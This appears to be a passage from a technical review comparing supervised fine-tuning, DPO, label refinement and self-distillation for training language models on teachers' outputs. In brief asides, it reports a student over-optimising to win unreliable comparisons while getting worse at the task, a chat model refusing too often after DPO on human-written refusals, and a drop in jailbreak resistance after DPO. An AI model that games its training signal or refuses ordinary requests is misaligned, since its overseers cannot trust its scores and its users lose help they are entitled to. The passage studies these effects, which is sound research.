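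Jeong and colleagues tested this with SFT on hospital summaries, using edits that GPT-5.5 simulated from clinicians' own summaries. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a measure of agreement with the clinicians' medical terms rose from 0.25 to 0.38, but factual accuracy, scored from 1 to 5, fell from 3.39 to 1.94. They then had GPT-5.5 find the edits that the patient's records didn't support, and undid those edits before training. This kept much of the improvement with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared the trained and untrained models' summaries for ten patients. They found the untrained model's summary better supported by the records in eight cases when the trained model had learned from the raw edits, but in only one when it had learned from the filtered edits.

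## How the quality of the teacher decides the comparison

Misra and colleagues' strong and weak editors differed only in how thoroughly they edited, but teachers can differ much more. Some write better than the student, some write worse, some judge better than they write, and some are wrong most of the time. These differences affect SFT and DPO unequally. SFT makes the student more like the preferred answers, so its results depend on how good those answers are. DPO depends more on the gap between the two answers in a pair and on whether the teacher ranked them correctly.

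### Zephyr's demonstrations and rankings

Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Mistral base model entirely on other models' outputs. For SFT, they used about 200,000 dialogues from GPT-3.5. For DPO, they used UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts, each with four models' answers rated by GPT-4. They paired the highest-rated answer, as the preferred one, with a random one of the other three, as the rejected one, so the student learned from GPT-4's ratings rather than its writing.

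The table shows what each stage contributed after one pass over its data. At that time, AlpacaEval measured wins against text-davinci-003, a much weaker baseline than the GPT-4-Turbo used in AlpacaEval 2.0. GPT-4 was the judge in both tests.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT on GPT-3.5's dialogues | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| The same, then SFT on the top-rated answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
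| The same, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

Without the SFT stage, the student struggled with the chat format and filled its answers with turn markers. After that stage, DPO scored much higher than more SFT on the same preferred answers, partly because the extra SFT made the student worse. This may be because the best of four answers from a mixed group of models can still be worse than GPT-3.5's. DPO's gain over the first SFT stage was smaller, and on AlpacaEval the gain of 0.4 points was well within the standard error of 1.2. The final model had three passes of DPO and scored 7.34 and 90.6%, even though the student already ranked the training pairs almost perfectly after one pass.

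### SFT on the judge's own answers

GPT-4 is a better model than GPT-3.5, so Zephyr's DPO stage changed the teacher as well as the loss. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, separated the two. They took about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a public dataset with answers from GPT-3.5, and trained Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek base models in three ways:

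1. SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts.
2. SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then DPO on the rest with GPT-4's preferences.
3. SFT on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.

Each DPO pair contained one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from the student, because this worked better than two answers from the student. GPT-4 chose between the two answers and also judged the final test with the same instructions, which should have favoured DPO.

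DPO often beat SFT by more than ten percentage points when SFT was trained on GPT-3.5's answers. But SFT on GPT-4's answers matched or beat DPO for every base model. With Mistral-7B, DPO raised the win rate by 14.4 points over its SFT starting point, while SFT on GPT-4's answers raised it by roughly 20 or more. Results were similar with Claude in GPT-4's place. When the DPO pipeline also used GPT-4's answers as demonstrations, it did little or no better than SFT alone. The researchers concluded that the gains from the preference stage had come mostly from making up for weak demonstrations.

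The main exception was Llama-7B, which gained little from DPO even after weak demonstrations. To test whether its poor samples were the cause, Sharma and colleagues swapped the preference data of Llama-7B and Mistral-7B. Llama-7B scored 45.0% with its own pairs and 47.6% with Mistral-7B's, while Mistral-7B scored 71.1% with its own pairs and 68.5% with Llama-7B's. The choice of base model therefore mattered much more than which model generated the answers in the pairs.

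They illustrate a possible reason for SFT's success with 100 answers sorted by reward. A weak student's samples centre on the 40th percentile and a strong teacher's on the 80th. Comparing pairs of the student's samples gives almost no information about answers as good as the teacher's usual ones, so SFT on the teacher's answers leads to higher reward. This doesn't explain why DPO added so little when GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations, because the pairs then contained GPT-4's answers too. SPIN's theory explains that case better. If the judge nearly always prefers the teacher's answer to the student's, DPO has the same ideal end point as SFT.

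Differences in tuning may again have affected the comparison. The researchers tried three learning rates and up to nine passes for SFT, but one learning rate, one value of β and at most three passes for DPO.

For a fixed number of prompts, SFT on a model's answers can also be cheaper. Sharma and colleagues point out that a model must read both answers to judge between them, which can cost more than writing one. They warn against applying their result to human feedback, because people often find judging answers easier than writing them.

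The models in this experiment are long out of date, and the mismatch between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was common in datasets of the time. A mismatch between demonstrator and judge can't explain every gain from DPO. If it did, DPO should add little once the demonstrations are as good as the judge. But a newer model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, had already trained on answers from people and GPT-4o, and DPO with GPT-4o as the judge still raised its average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.0.

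### Learning from two weak models

The figures for Tülu 3 come from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether DPO needs a strong teacher. The hypothesis is that a student can learn from the difference in quality between two answers (the "delta") even if both are worse than what the student already writes.

One test used only UltraFeedback answers from models clearly weaker than Llama-3.2-3B. Two Llama models were trained on pairs of these answers and, separately, on the preferred answers alone. In another test, the preferred answers were the 8-billion-parameter student's own and the rejected ones came from the 3-billion-parameter model. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks.

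| Student and pairs | Before | SFT on preferred answers | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, weak UltraFeedback pairs | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, weak UltraFeedback pairs | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, own answers over the 3B model's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

SFT made the student worse each time and DPO made it slightly better. When the researchers reversed the last set of pairs, DPO lowered the score to 63.2, so the order of the answers mattered.

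A simpler experiment shows how far DPO can go beyond its examples. Llama-3.2-3B used 5.9 bold headings per answer on average. SFT on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred answers with three headings to answers with two raised it to 81.1, and the student turned nearly every word into a heading. The pairs always favour more headings, so the student gets no signal to stop at three. Going beyond the examples is useful when the goal is a general improvement in quality, but it could be harmful when the goal is a particular degree of something, such as length or caution.

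The largest experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT and reused the prompts of the Tülu 3 preference dataset. The developers of that dataset had collected answers from models with up to 72 billion parameters and spent about $10,000 on having GPT-4o judge them. Geng and colleagues instead used answers from two small models from the same family and always labelled the larger model's answer as preferred.

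| Pairs for DPO | Average score of the model that wrote the preferred answers | Student's average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 dataset | much larger models | 63.0 |

The best weak pairs did as well as the original dataset. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was about level with the student overall, but it was not weak at mathematics. It scored 63.1% on MATH, a set of competition problems, where the student rose from 31.2% to 42.6%. The GSM8K results are better evidence for the hypothesis. Llama-3.2-3B scored 75.7% and the student 76.0%, yet training on the Llama pairs raised the student's score to 81.5%.

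The simple rule of always preferring the larger model matched GPT-4o's choice on 80.5% of the best pairs. Relabelling those pairs with GPT-4o gave an average of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from the size rule.

### How large a difference, and how good an answer

Geng and colleagues also trained the student on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Results improved with the gap in quality until it reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. The preferred answers needed to be roughly as good as the student's own, but making them better added little. Pan and colleagues, in contrast, gained seven points or more by improving the preferred answers. They measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 instead of an average over many benchmarks, which may explain some of the disagreement.

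SFT helped only when the answers came from a model stronger than the student, and it helped more as that model became stronger. Even so, DPO with preferred answers from the 3-billion-parameter model beat SFT on answers from the 72-billion-parameter one. The comparison favours DPO, because the researchers kept the best DPO result for each source of preferred answers. The student had also already had SFT on strong answers, which the researchers acknowledge may have left it less to learn from a second round.

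Two of the 21 datasets made the student worse. In both, answers from the 72-billion-parameter model were preferred to those from the next two sizes down, and the student became less likely to give either answer in a pair. The rejected answers were much better than the student's own, so DPO was training the student away from good answers. The same problem could arise when a strong teacher slightly improves another strong model's text. In most corrections the student wrote the draft, so the rejected text can't be far above the student's level.

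The student may also learn unintended differences between the paired models. After DPO on the best Qwen pairs, Tülu's average resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues suspect this happened because the preferred 3-billion-parameter Qwen model is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5-billion-parameter one. But resistance also fell, to 82.0, with the Llama pairs, where the preferred model was more resistant, and to 79.1 with the Tülu 3 dataset. The shared prompts are probably part of the cause, as the researchers suggest.

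### Why the difference can point the right way

The paper proves a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple method of sorting inputs into two classes. A model here is a vector θ, and its accuracy depends only on its angle to the correct vector θ*. An angle of 36° means 80% accuracy, and 90° means pure guessing. A preference loss simpler than DPO's, with no reference policy and no logistic weight, moves the student on average in the direction

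θ_c/‖θ_c‖ − θ_r/‖θ_r‖,

where θ_c is the better teacher and θ_r the worse one. The better teacher has a smaller angle to θ*, so the difference between the two always has a component toward θ*, however bad both are.

The difference also contains the teachers' errors. Write α for the cosine of a model's angle to θ*, with α_0 for the student. A small step helps if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α_0²) − α_0 · overlap > 0.

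The overlap measures how closely the direction of the leftover errors matches that of the student's own errors. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, so the overlap is usually close to zero. Geng and colleagues calculate that, with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with accuracies of 70% and 60% would help a student that is 80% accurate.

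The condition doesn't determine how much they would help, which depends on how the models' errors are related. If the errors of all three models are unrelated, stopping training at the best point raises the student's accuracy only from 80.0% to 80.2%, and training indefinitely lowers it to 57%. If the two teachers' errors point in the same direction, most of that error cancels in the subtraction, and the student can reach 87%. This suggests a reason to take both answers from one model family, since related models probably share many mistakes.

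When the student is already better than the preferred answers, a loss such as APO-down, which eventually lowers the probability of both the preferred and rejected answers, seems a natural choice. Geng and colleagues tested only DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference policy. SimPO averaged 62.4 on the best Qwen pairs.

### Olmo 3 and a failed replication

*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of open models, applies delta learning to reasoning. Further SFT on reasoning traces from Qwen3 32B hurt the student, but DPO helped when it used the same traces as the preferred answers, paired with worse ones.

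In the 32-billion-parameter version, scores on 14 of 17 tests rose between the SFT and DPO stages, and the average over all 17 rose by 2.0 points. The score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose from 75.8% to 81.9%, and the score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition rose from 66.2% to 70.7%. Scores on two tests of following precise instructions fell by about three points each, though later reinforcement learning more than reversed these losses. The 7-billion-parameter version shows a similar pattern. Starting reinforcement learning after DPO also gave larger improvements than starting it straight after SFT.

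Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, had much less success. They started with a preference dataset for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, in which the answers came from many models and a judge had ranked them. They kept the prompts but replaced the answers with ones from just two models, one larger and one smaller. Training on the original dataset raised the student's average on four tests from 38.8% to 43.6%. Training on answers from a single pair of models gave 38.6%, averaged over several choices of pair. Six other students, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also did worse with a single pair than with the original data.

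Their explanation is that two fixed models differ in style on every prompt. Suppose a fraction p_c of the larger model's answers have some feature, such as bullet points, and a fraction p_r of the smaller model's do. Guessing the preferred answer from that feature alone is then right with probability

1/2 + |p_c − p_r|/2.

If bullet points appear in 80% of one model's answers and 30% of the other's, they are enough to guess which model wrote an answer 75% of the time. Adding more prompts doesn't lower this figure, and it can be higher within one kind of task, such as mathematics. DPO can then teach the student the style instead of the quality, as it did when Huang and Goyal always preferred Gemma's answers. Taking answers from more models weakens the link between style and preference, because the same style then appears in both preferred and rejected answers. Curci and colleagues found that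 this helped most of their students even without a judge, though it didn't close the whole gap.

This doesn't overturn the earlier result. Geng and colleagues had also used a single pair on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, and it averaged 55.0, compared with 54.8 for that model's original dataset. The studies differ in student size and in the models that wrote the pairs, and neither has isolated which of these matters. Light corrections should be less prone to the problem because they keep much of the draft's style.

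### A teacher that is often wrong

In delta learning, the larger model is reliably better on average. The situation is worse when the teacher both writes bad demonstrations and misjudges answers. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) simulated this in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* by having small models teach larger ones. They used Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B on GSM8K, database queries from the BIRD benchmark, and a mixture of ordinary and unsafe requests.

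The researchers trained each small teacher model on correct answers to half the problems, then had it write demonstrations for the other half. They trained a second copy of the small model to judge which of two answers was better. SFT on the faulty demonstrations made every student better than its teacher. The students still did much worse than with SFT on correct answers, because they also learned some of the teacher's mistakes.

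The same comparisons can then improve the student in two ways. One is to sample pairs of answers from the student and train it with DPO. The other is iterative label refinement (ILR), which uses the comparisons to improve the demonstrations:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train a separate student on each with SFT.
2. Have each student answer the prompts from the half it hasn't seen, so that it can't repeat mistakes it has memorised.
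3. Ask the teacher to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. Replace up to 15% of the demonstrations, choosing the cases where the teacher is most confident.
5. Train a new student on the updated set, starting from the base model, and repeat.

If 150 of 1,000 demonstrations change in a round, and the teacher is right about 70% of those changes, 105 wrong answers might become right and 45 right answers might become wrong, a net gain of 60 correct answers. Some supervision is essential, because replacing demonstrations without any comparisons made the students worse.

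The table shows accuracy on GSM8K with Gemma 2B as the teacher and Mistral 7B as the student. The third row is a version of DPO that pairs an original demonstration with an answer from the student.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| IPO | 36.0% | 35.7% | 35.0% | 34.6% |
| DPO with demonstrations in the pairs | 36.3% | 36.2% | 35.4% | 34.8% |
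| ILR | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

All the methods perform similarly in the first round, and the differences could be chance. In later rounds, ILR improves while the others decline. ILR also does better than DPO in the other three combinations of task and models. The teacher in the table was less accurate than the student, so it must have been wrong on more than 60% of such problems.

### Why DPO declined or stalled

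With perfect comparisons, DPO improved the same student, and smaller values of β worked better. With the unreliable teacher's comparisons, only a narrow range of large β values gave any improvement. At smaller values the student over-optimised, meaning it kept getting better at winning the comparisons while getting worse at the task.

A large β is also a problem, because it keeps the student close to a reference model that has learned the teacher's mistakes. Ye and colleagues describe a dilemma in which correcting those mistakes requires a large change, but a large change is unsafe when the comparisons are unreliable. ILR avoids this dilemma by starting again from the base model each round. After one round, its student was more accurate than DPO's students and further from the original SFT model in KL divergence.

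It also matters whether the judge's errors are random or systematic. If a judge picks the wrong answer in a random 30% of comparisons, the DPO loss on repeated pairs still has its minimum on the correct side, at a log-ratio gap of 0.85/β. But a small model that misunderstands a kind of problem tends to repeat the same mistake. The labels for those problems then always favour the wrong answer, with no correct labels to limit the damage. Two versions of DPO designed for noisy labels, which assume random errors, also failed to match ILR.

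This may also explain why the labels in delta learning did less harm, even though about a fifth of them disagreed with GPT-4o. There the preferred answers came from a better model, so the preferences pointed in the right direction on average. In the DPO runs here, both answers came from the same student, and only the teacher's judgement determined which one was preferred. Neither study tested this explanation.

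ILR changes the starting point as well as the loss, so its success doesn't show that SFT itself is more robust to bad comparisons. A useful control would restart DPO from an SFT model trained on the refined demonstrations. Ye and colleagues suggest this combination but didn't try it.

When the experiment was repeated with people, online workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and up to a minute for each comparison. One worker who was asked to explain a "random forest" described a natural forest missing from maps, and ILR replaced this with the student's explanation of the machine-learning method. With 1,000 comparisons per method in each of two rounds, ILR again improved the 70-billion-parameter student more than DPO did. With a large β, DPO improved the student slowly, while a small β brought quick improvement at first and then hardly any. The workers' comparisons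 seemed fairly reliable, so in this case the weakness was mainly in their demonstrations.

These results depend heavily on how weak the small models were. Gemma 2B failed most school mathematics problems, while the slightly larger Qwen 2.5 3B, which Geng and colleagues used a few months later, solved 77.7% of them. Repeating the experiment with current models would require harder tasks, on which the teacher might make different kinds of errors.

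### A very small student

*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026) compared supervised fine-tuning and DPO on GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019. The main task was to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, with 283,000 correctly labelled examples as the teacher.

SFT alone reached 89.9% accuracy, DPO alone 89.5%, and SFT followed by DPO 90.1%. Each figure is the best checkpoint from a single run, so the order could easily change. The results are close because the task has only two possible labels, and preferring the right one to the wrong one adds no information beyond the right label itself. The probability of the correct label is σ(d), where d is its logit minus the other label's, which makes the SFT loss −log σ(d). The paper's DPO loss has no reference policy, so it is −log σ(βd). At β = 1 the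 two losses are identical, and at the paper's β = 0.2 they differ only in how quickly the gradient shrinks as d grows.

Other choices made more difference. With about 15 minutes of training, two passes over the full dataset gave 86.8%, compared with 83.3% for ten passes over a tenth of it. Training all the weights instead of a small LoRA adapter raised the score by more than a point.

Feng and Yang also trained the model to continue Shakespeare's sonnets, where the losses do differ. They used DPO to train the model to prefer Shakespeare's lines to its own. DPO scored at most 0.3 points higher than SFT on a measure of overlap with the original text, about as much as the score varied between random seeds. The gain disappeared when they created five pairs for each prompt instead of one. The experiment used only 65 to 97 prompts and a small model, so it is weak evidence of how either loss would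 perform with an excellent teacher and a larger student.

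## Training on another model's text or on the student's own

Training on a teacher's answers can harm a student even when those answers are better than anything the student would write. SFT on those answers uses only the teacher's text, whereas the DPO experiments described so far usually included the student's own samples. The source of the training text may therefore explain part of the difference between SFT and DPO.

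### Chat answers that lowered mathematics scores

In experiments from 2026, researchers collected several models' answers to Alpaca, a public set of everyday chat requests, and used SFT with LoRA to train other models on them. They then gave each student 200 problems from each of four tests. Scores mostly held up on MMLU and on IFEval, which tests following precise instructions. But some students did much worse than they had before training when given problems from MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and from a set of olympiad problems. Removing the few simple mathematics questions from the training data made no difference.

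MMLU needs only a one-token answer, while the mathematics tests need long reasoning, and scores fell more on the harder problems. Qwen students also got worse after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger models, so imitating a weak teacher can't be the whole explanation. The harm also didn't depend much on how improbable the teacher's text was under the student model. Lists of three-digit numbers from Llama-3.1-8B were less predictable to the students than its chat answers, but did much less damage.

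Another test ruled out general damage to the weights. The researchers trained the student on a mix of its own text, labelled "mode A", and the teacher's text, labelled "mode B". Afterwards the student did badly at mathematics only when the prompt specified mode B.

The researchers concluded that SFT had pushed the students into a style of reasoning they weren't good at. Qwen models normally write mathematics in LaTeX and markdown, but stopped after training on Llama's answers. A little more SFT on chat answers that the student had written before the experiment, none of them about mathematics, usually restored most of its score. Starting each solution with some of the original model's text also helped. Models with a separate reasoning mode kept their ability if they had trained only on the teacher's final answers.

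Most students recovered quickly, which suggests that they had not lost the underlying skill, though the researchers call each piece of evidence weak by itself. One result fits this explanation less well. When they trained all the weights of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model instead of using LoRA, it did badly in both modes, and training on its own text didn't fully restore its performance.

A student's own text can also be off-policy. The same researchers had students write like pirates under a system prompt, then trained them on those answers without the prompt. This did little or no harm, except on IFEval, which penalises some features of pirate speech.

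### What DPO did with the same kind of text

The researchers also tried DPO, but described the results only informally, in replies to readers, and gave no scores. They said it caused no such loss of ability. However, it failed to teach a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to talk like a pirate from pairs in which Llama-3.1-8B had written both the preferred pirate answer and the rejected normal one. Longer training, a higher learning rate and DPO-Positive didn't solve the problem. Lowering β worked best, but the student then spoke like a pirate only sometimes and answered some ordinary requests with an endless string of brackets and asterisks.

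Both results make sense if DPO ignores what the two answers share. Llama's habits appear in both answers, so they largely cancel, as the shared text of a draft and its revision does. The Qwen student then learns to rank two texts that it would rarely write, which it can do without changing what it does write. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) warns that DPO may fail for this reason when the preferred answers are unlikely for the student, and proposes first making them more likely with a short SFT stage on easy questions. One reader's informal test is consistent with this. After the reader added a request to play a fictional character to every prompt, a larger Qwen model talked like a pirate in about 60% of new cases.

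DPO can do harm too. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, describe the safety training of Index-1.9B, a small chat model from Bilibili. When they used human-written refusals as the preferred answers, the model refused too often and lost other abilities. They avoided both problems by having the model write the refusals itself, under a system prompt that told it to refuse. Both versions used the DPO loss, so the different results came from the source of the text, though the report gives no figures for this comparison.

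In *CapTrack* (2026), which measured forgetting after training on legal and medical data, SFT caused the most forgetting in every group of abilities. DPO caused much less, with an average loss of 2.71% in a run with matched training conditions. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) found only small losses, within measurement error, for several preference methods, but half of its training data was general preference data, which helps preserve old abilities. A method can also cause little forgetting because it changes the student little, as DPO did in LEAP, so comparisons of forgetting need to account for how much the student learned.

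### On-policy distillation

A student can keep to its own text and still learn from a teacher at every token. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer, and the teacher computes the probability it would have given each token. The reward for a token is

log π_teacher(token) − log π_θ(token),

with both probabilities conditioned on the prompt and the student's text so far. Averaged over the student's samples, this is minus the reverse KL divergence at that position, so raising the reward brings the student closer to the teacher in situations the student actually reaches. If the student gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and the teacher gives them 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the rewards are +1.95, −1.79 and −0.41.

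*On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, illustrates this with a question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated the question as pure arithmetic and overlooked that the ice would melt. The teacher gave low probabilities to the phrases that began the faulty reasoning, but not to the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from them. DPO would have lowered the probability of every token in the student's response with the same weight.

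Thinking Machines first trained Qwen3-8B-Base with SFT on answers to 400,000 prompts, which brought it to 60% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. On-policy distillation with about 77,000 prompts then raised the score to 70%. Extrapolating from the SFT results, the company estimated that reaching 70% with more SFT would take about two million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computation as on-policy distillation. The 30-fold figure includes the computation needed to generate the teacher's answers.

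The compute figure for SFT is therefore an estimate. The teacher also changed, from QwQ-32B, which wrote the SFT answers, to the fully trained Qwen3-8B, which scored the student's tokens. The report also cites the Qwen developers' results, which compare on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning rather than with SFT. From a similar starting point, distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours and reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920.

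A second experiment used on-policy distillation to undo forgetting. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, sometimes mixed with chat answers from Qwen3-8B itself. The company then distilled the original Qwen3-8B into the trained model on general chat prompts.

| Model | Questions about the company | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
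| Trained on 70% documents, 30% own chat answers | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

The last step restored most of the lost ability without removing the new knowledge. For the chat part of the mixture, the model's own answers worked better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B, consistent with the Alpaca experiments.

But SFT on a model's own text isn't automatically safe. When the company trained Qwen3-32B on its own fresh samples, its IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate. The three-answer example suggests why. If a student with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 samples the second answer, SFT moves the logits in the direction (−0.1, +0.4, −0.3). The average over all three possible samples is exactly zero, but each step still moves the student, and after a few steps the fixed samples no longer match what it would write. On-policy distillation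 from an identical teacher gives every token a reward of zero, so nothing moves. (For a student that has already drifted far from its old style, the pull of its old text can easily outweigh this noise, which is why such text helped after the Alpaca training.)

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) concludes that, in a simple classification model, reinforcement learning on the model's own samples causes no drift in style on average, although finite samples add fluctuations.

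The drawback of on-policy distillation is that the teacher must provide its token probabilities and usually has to share the student's vocabulary. Neither a person nor a model that returns only text can teach this way.

### Self-distillation from a demonstration

Self-distillation avoids this by using the student as its own teacher. The student answers from the prompt alone, and the same model, shown some extra information, scores the answer's tokens. LEAP had already let a student correct itself with privileged information, but its teacher wrote corrections for SFT instead of scoring tokens.

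Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, call their version SDFT (self-distillation fine-tuning). For each prompt x, the teacher sees an expert demonstration c and an instruction to answer in its own words. They justify the method with the mirror-descent update π_{k+1} ∝ π_k·exp(r/β), taking the demonstration-shown model as an approximation of the ideal next policy. The implied reward is then

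r(y) = log π(y|x, c) − log π_k(y|x).

This has the same form as the reward in SPIN, with the informed model in place of the outside teacher. Any target policy can be written this way, so the formula doesn't show that the target is good. Whether it is good depends on how well the model uses the demonstration. On a tool-calling test, Qwen2.5-7B solved 42% of tasks alone and all of them with the demonstrations. The informed model also stayed closer to the original (KL divergence 0.68) than a student trained on the demonstrations with SFT did (1.26).

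The table gives accuracy on each new skill, with the average on six tests of earlier abilities in brackets. "SFT, then restoring" adds Thinking Machines' method of distilling from the original model.

| Training | Science | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 (65.5) | 42.9 (65.5) | 30.1 (65.5) |
| SFT | 66.2 (53.4) | 63.2 (56.0) | 35.5 (60.2) |
| SFT, then restoring | 66.0 (60.2) | 63.1 (63.7) | 35.6 (62.6) |
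| SDFT | 70.2 (64.5) | 70.6 (65.4) | 40.2 (65.4) |

SDFT learned more and forgot much less. To test whether the better teacher or the on-policy sampling was responsible, Shenfeld and colleagues also used the informed model's answers for SFT and for offline distillation on the tool-use task. Both improved on SFT with the original demonstrations, but neither matched SDFT, so the student's own samples contributed to the gain on the new skill. The forgetting results are less conclusive because the researchers chose each method's settings only by its score on the new task.

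Another experiment relates to the reasoning-style explanation. Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length, was trained on medical demonstrations that contained no reasoning. Its accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5% with SFT but rose to 43.7% with SDFT. Its answers became nearly a third shorter with SFT and only about a tenth shorter with SDFT.

Self-distillation also has limits. A 3-billion-parameter student learned less from SDFT than from SFT because it couldn't make good use of demonstrations, while a 14-billion-parameter student scored seven points higher with SDFT. Training with SDFT took about four times as long as with SFT. Students also sometimes began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text" when the prompt included no such text. This is a mild form of LEAP's realisability gap, and leaving the first few tokens out of the loss reduced it. Like DPO with pirate speech, SDFT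 worked poorly for teaching a very different way of writing, such as explicit reasoning to a model that didn't already reason.

### Self-distillation from feedback

The extra information can also be feedback on the student's attempt. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced SDPO (self-distillation policy optimisation). After a failed attempt at a programming problem, SDPO gives the model the error message, or a correct solution from another of its attempts, and has it score the failed program again. In one example, the student wrote a function that returned the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was to leave out n. With this feedback, the model gave a low probability mainly to the code that set the end of the range.

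On 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%. SFT on the informed model's successful answers reached 42.7%, and GRPO, which rewards whole answers for being correct, reached 41.2%. The students trained on these same problems, and hidden tests checked their programs. The average score on tests of other abilities fell from 43.5 to 42.4 with SDPO, 41.8 with GRPO and 41.4 with SFT. SDPO's drop was only about a point smaller than SFT's, a much smaller advantage than in the SDFT experiments.

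Hübotter and colleagues also found a possible drawback of showing a teacher the student's draft. When the informed model was given the student's failed program as well as the feedback, its new program produced the same test output as the failed one 30% of the time, compared with 10% without the draft. A student trained with the draft in the teacher's prompt reached 44.5% instead of 48.3%. A teacher that revises a draft may likewise keep its mistaken approach, though a stronger teacher should be less prone to this.

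### A return to preference pairs

Preference-based self-distillation (PBSD) turns the two versions of the model into a source of pairs. Yu, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Based Self-Distillation*, have the student answer a prompt and the informed model, which sees a worked solution, answer it too. The informed answer y⁺ is always preferred to the student's current answer y⁻. The loss is DPO's, except that the reference is the informed model π_T instead of the student's earlier policy:

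L = −log σ( β·log( π_θ(y⁺)/π_T(y⁺) ) − β·log( π_θ(y⁻)/π_T(y⁻) ) ).

These resemble the correction pairs at the start of this reference, except that the informed model writes a new answer instead of editing the draft, and each round uses new samples from the student.

Yu and colleagues derive a target that is better than the informed model itself, π_T reweighted by exp(r/β) for some reward r. But the pairs contain no independent judgement of quality, only the rule that the informed answer wins. The argument used for SPIN then gives the ideal result of one round as

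π_new ∝ π_T · (π_T/π_old)^(1/β),

where π_old is the student that wrote the rejected answers. As in SPIN, the only resting point is the teacher's own distribution, here π_T. With β = 1 and the probabilities used above, exact rounds would swing the first answer from 0.10 to 0.97 and back forever. Small gradient steps avoid this and move the student toward the informed model, which is still a large improvement if that model solves nearly every problem.

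The table compares results for Qwen3 models of three sizes. Each cell gives the average score on three mathematics competitions, then accuracy on 94 tool-use tasks. OPSD is an earlier method that matches the informed model's token probabilities directly.

| Training | 8B | 4B | 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5, 61.3 | 60.9, 45.7 | 37.3, 36.9 |
| SFT | 59.4, 61.7 | 59.7, 51.1 | 36.4, 39.7 |
| SDFT | 63.1, 62.8 | 62.5, 41.8 | 42.9, 38.3 |
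| OPSD | 64.2, 65.6 | 63.5, 53.9 | 43.2, 37.2 |
| PBSD | 65.2, 72.0 | 64.0, 60.6 | 44.3, 44.7 |

SFT lowered the mathematics average at every size, while all the methods that used the student's own samples raised it. PBSD beat OPSD by about a point or less in mathematics. It led by more in tool use, but with 94 tasks a score of 72% has a margin of error of about nine points. On AIME 2025, one of the three competitions, scores kept improving during training with PBSD but peaked early and then declined with OPSD.

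The experiments didn't include ordinary DPO on the same pairs, so they can't show whether the informed reference helps. SDFT also did much worse at tool use than in its own paper, which suggests that these methods are sensitive to the student and the settings.

### Forgetting and the learning rate

Most comparisons of SFT with on-policy methods change several things at once. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) varied them separately. They distilled teachers with 7 and 8 billion parameters into students with 1 to 1.5 billion, on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems. Either the teacher or the student generated the text, and the loss was either the forward or the reverse KL divergence between their full next-token distributions. Forward KL on the teacher's text is essentially SFT with the teacher's whole distribution as the target instead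 of one sampled token.

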